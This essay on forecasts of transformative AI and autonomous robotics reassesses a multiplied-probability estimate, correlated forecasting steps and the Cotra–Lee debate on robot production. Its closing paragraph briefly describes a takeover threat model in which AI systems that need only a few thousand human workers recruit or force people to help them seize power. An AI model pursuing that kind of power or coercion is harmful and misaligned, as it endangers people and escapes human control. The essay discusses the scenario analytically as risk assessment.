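Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took the first approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance at about 10 to 45 percent. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of training and any robot body. This is a much higher bar than transforming the economy. Driverless vehicles that ended every driving job would not meet it, and neither would robots that could do most manual work but cost more than low-paid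 workers.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Computing costs under $25 per hour of human-level work | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
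| AI systems don't cause or advise a delay | 90% | 95% |
| No war causes too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
| No pandemic does | 90% | 95% |
| No economic depression does | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The probabilities for the three hardware steps (computing costs, robots, and chips and power) multiply to 4.4 percent. The forecast would therefore stay below 5 percent even if success on the algorithms were certain and nothing interrupted progress.

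The cost step lowers the estimate the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, about 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. They multiply by 1,000 because an artificial network needed about 1,000 units to imitate one real nerve cell, and by another 100 because nerve cells also compute when they don't fire. On 2023 chips, that much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

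They expected better chips to cut this 10- to 100-fold by 2043, so AI would also have to use far less computing than a brain. They had little idea whether it would, so they gave equal odds to ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. The resulting estimate of 16 percent seems to leave out combinations that cost exactly $25 an hour. Including them would raise it to about 25 percent.

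### The same assumptions in 2026

For some kinds of work, AI has already reached the low end of that range. GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for software tasks that take a person an hour, and Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workers comes to about 15 per H100. If each digital worker needed 10²⁰ FLOP per second, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have replaced only about 200 people.

Current models still can't do most jobs, and more capable ones may need more computing power. But if AI that can do nearly all work needs no more than 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the lowest level that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider, then their chip forecasts make the cost step about 98 percent likely. The chance that all ten steps happen would then rise from 0.4 to 2.4 percent.

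Chip sales have grown much faster than the forecasters expected. They put Nvidia's data centre sales at about $16 billion a year in early 2023 and considered continued growth of 50 percent a year an aggressive assumption. Fortune reported sales of $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026, an annual rate more than five times what 50 percent growth would have produced.

The paper's caution about manufacturing has held up better than its caution about demand. ASML, which makes the EUV machines used to produce advanced chips, was building about 15 a quarter when the paper came out and sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia could still grow, partly by charging more per chip and partly because it used only about 0.5 percent of the most advanced wafers in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that Nvidia could in theory expand about 100-fold by taking wafers from phones and laptops. AI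 chips have since used up most of that reserve, so further growth depends much more on new machines.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 67 percent chance of building 100 gigawatts of power for AGI by 2043 and a 33 percent chance of building 1,000. The world's data centres already have 120 gigawatts of capacity, and another 120 should open by 2030, so 100 gigawatts for AGI looks likely well before 2043. But 1,000 gigawatts is twice the average electricity output of the United States.

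They assume a robot that lasts 20,000 hours and costs at most $200,000, or $10 an hour. Today's humanoids roughly meet the price but have not yet been shown to last that long. They calculate that manufacturers might have to make 40 million robots a year to do a tenth of the world's work. That is 2,500 times the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, or 11.3 doublings. Production would reach 40 million a year before 2043 if it doubled every 18 months, which is much slower than its recent growth. If durability improves, the 60 percent estimate looks too low.

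### When steps succeed or fail together

Five independent steps with a 60 percent chance each have a joint chance of

0.6⁵ ≈ 8 percent

If the five always succeed or fail together, the joint chance is 60 percent. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research goes well, in which case each step has a 90 percent chance, and that otherwise each has only 30 percent. Each step still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

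½ · 0.9⁵ + ½ · 0.3⁵ ≈ 30 percent

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each success. Success at the first step suggests that research is going well, which raises the chance of the second from 60 to 75 percent. The next three steps have chances of 84, 88 and 89 percent. A forecaster who uses 60 percent for every step gets a result just over a quarter of the correct one.

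Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this mistake, citing the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance of clearing each, and arrived at a 2 percent chance overall. They say they avoided the mistake by assuming, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's. Dependence can also lower the odds. They think rivals might attack a country that was about to develop AGI, so they raised the chance of a severe war to 40 percent.

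But they did not fully avoid it. Their chips-and-power step gives equal weight to seven levels of need, the highest of which is more than a billion wafers. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, even 100 million wafers would cost about $110 for every hour of work the AI did. The previous step already rules that out by requiring that cost to be below $25. Without the three highest levels, the chance of making enough chips and power rises from 46 to 79 percent.

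The two software steps may also be closely linked. People learn a trade through years of trial and error, and an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef. To learn faster than people, AI would have to use simulations, many robots at once, or recordings of many people, as GEN-1 did. If the right algorithms also bring fast learning, the second step adds no further risk.

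| Cumulative change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.4% |
| AI needs at most 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 2.4% |
| Chips and power exclude cases that fail the cost step | 4.2% |
| Fast learning comes with the algorithms | 10.5% |

These changes leave the robot step and all five possible interruptions unchanged. Without the interruptions, the last figure would be 28 percent. The paper's conclusion that anything much above 10 percent is hard to defend therefore depends heavily on its estimate of the computing power AI needs. That estimate now looks too high for office work and remains untested for most physical work.

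AI could also link the steps by speeding up research on all of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt it would do so in time. They argue that the world already has millions of clever people who don't work on chips or AI, so the limit on research is willingness to pay for it. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because investment has grown rapidly for several years.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

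Cotra and Lee base their forecasts mostly on the growth of one input, robots. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI able to survive and grow without people might exist within five years, and more likely than not will by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

They disagree less about manufacturing than these dates suggest. In Cotra and Lee, Lee estimates that going from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion reliable ones would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asks him to imagine making 1,000 good robots in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. The table shows how long it would take to build 100 million or a billion robots at that rate of growth, if none wore out.

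| Robots made per year at the start | Doubling every 9 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12–15 years | 16–19 years | 30–37 years |
| 16,000 (humanoids in 2025) | 9–12 years | 12–15 years | 22–29 years |

Cotra's example falls within Lee's range. If Lee expects manufacturing to take 10 to 20 years and his median estimate is 50 years, he must expect another 30 to 40 years before suitable robots exist or the remaining obstacles disappear. Cotra thinks today's robots mainly lack good enough software, so in her view the 10 to 20 years may already have started. Even so, a fleet of 100 million by early 2036 would require production to double about every ten months from its 2025 level. A fleet of 10 million would be much easier to reach.

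Three other premises separate them:

- Lee doubts that anyone can extrapolate reliability. He says that Waymo's driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, yet nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. He has the same worry about how often robots will need repairs.
- Cotra expects general-purpose robots to pick up many odd jobs at once, as language models learned coding, essay writing and history together. Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1 to 5 percent of each job.
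- Cotra gives real weight to a route that needs few robots, in which highly intelligent AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that might take decades. He points out that people build excellent aircraft but still can't build a bird that lands on a branch.

The third premise makes Cotra's forecast harder to test, because slow growth in robot production would count against only part of it. To track the robot route, she would watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids made. She would push her date back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She also wants someone to map which tasks in chip and power production people still do. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. He would take rapid growth in their numbers as a sign that he is wrong, even if their hands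 were still poor.

By these tests, the evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on numbers, prices and software, but it doesn't settle Lee's concern about repairs. Most buyers don't yet use humanoids for ordinary work, so their growing numbers are weaker evidence of usefulness than Lee assumed in the test.

### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

Driverless vehicles are the best available test of how a robot spreads once it seems to work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive. The earliest was from 1940, and eight came from Tesla's chief executive. By 2023, the predicted dates had passed for 27 of them, and all 27 had been too early.

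Waymo's record since then is more encouraging. The company, which began as a Google project in 2009, had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. It passed 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 400,000 by February 2026. Growth slowed over that period, from doubling about every five months to doubling about once a year. A forecaster extrapolating the early rate would have predicted about a million rides a week by February 2026.

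Starship, whose delivery robots Lee expected to see everywhere, had completed about 100,000 deliveries by August 2019 and 9 million by October 2025, when it had some 2,700 robots. Even if that fleet doubled every year, it would take about 15 years to reach 100 million robots. People should therefore expect a product that works well to remain rare in its early years, as Lee found, even when it is spreading fast.

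Waymo's history supports both Cotra and Lee. Cars were already available, so the long wait was for software, as Cotra says it is for humanoids. But people who watched impressive demonstrations could not tell how long the wait would be, as Lee argues. Humanoids may also spread more slowly than driverless taxis did, because Waymo could fit its equipment to cars that an established industry already made.

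### If some people stay

Both forecasts set an extreme standard, and a lower one would make the dates earlier. Lee's date would come at least a decade sooner if people willingly carried out an AI's instructions. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also begin their industrial explosion with AI-directed human labour, so very fast growth might start long before robots replaced everyone. In the multiplied forecast, letting people do the physical work removes the robot step and raises the adjusted estimate from 10.5 percent to about 18 percent.

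The more human workers a milestone allows, the earlier it can arrive. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems rely on tens of millions of workers, and thinks that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks the number would remain far higher because the leftover tasks are scattered. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines get stuck, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. If machines did 99 percent of the work of the world's roughly three billion workers, the remaining 1 percent would still require about 30 million people.

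That last 1 percent matters much less for economic growth than for self-sufficiency. In the production function with an elasticity of 0.5, output could still grow almost 100-fold if the amount of human work stayed fixed and had a weight of 1 percent. So even if Lee is right that AI will need people for another 50 years, the economy could change radically well before then.

The number of human workers AI systems need matters more for the risk that they seize power. Cotra points out that AI systems could not kill everyone without destroying themselves as long as they depended on human workers. But if they needed only a few thousand, they might find enough volunteers or force enough people to help. She expects a period in which machines do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are still essential.
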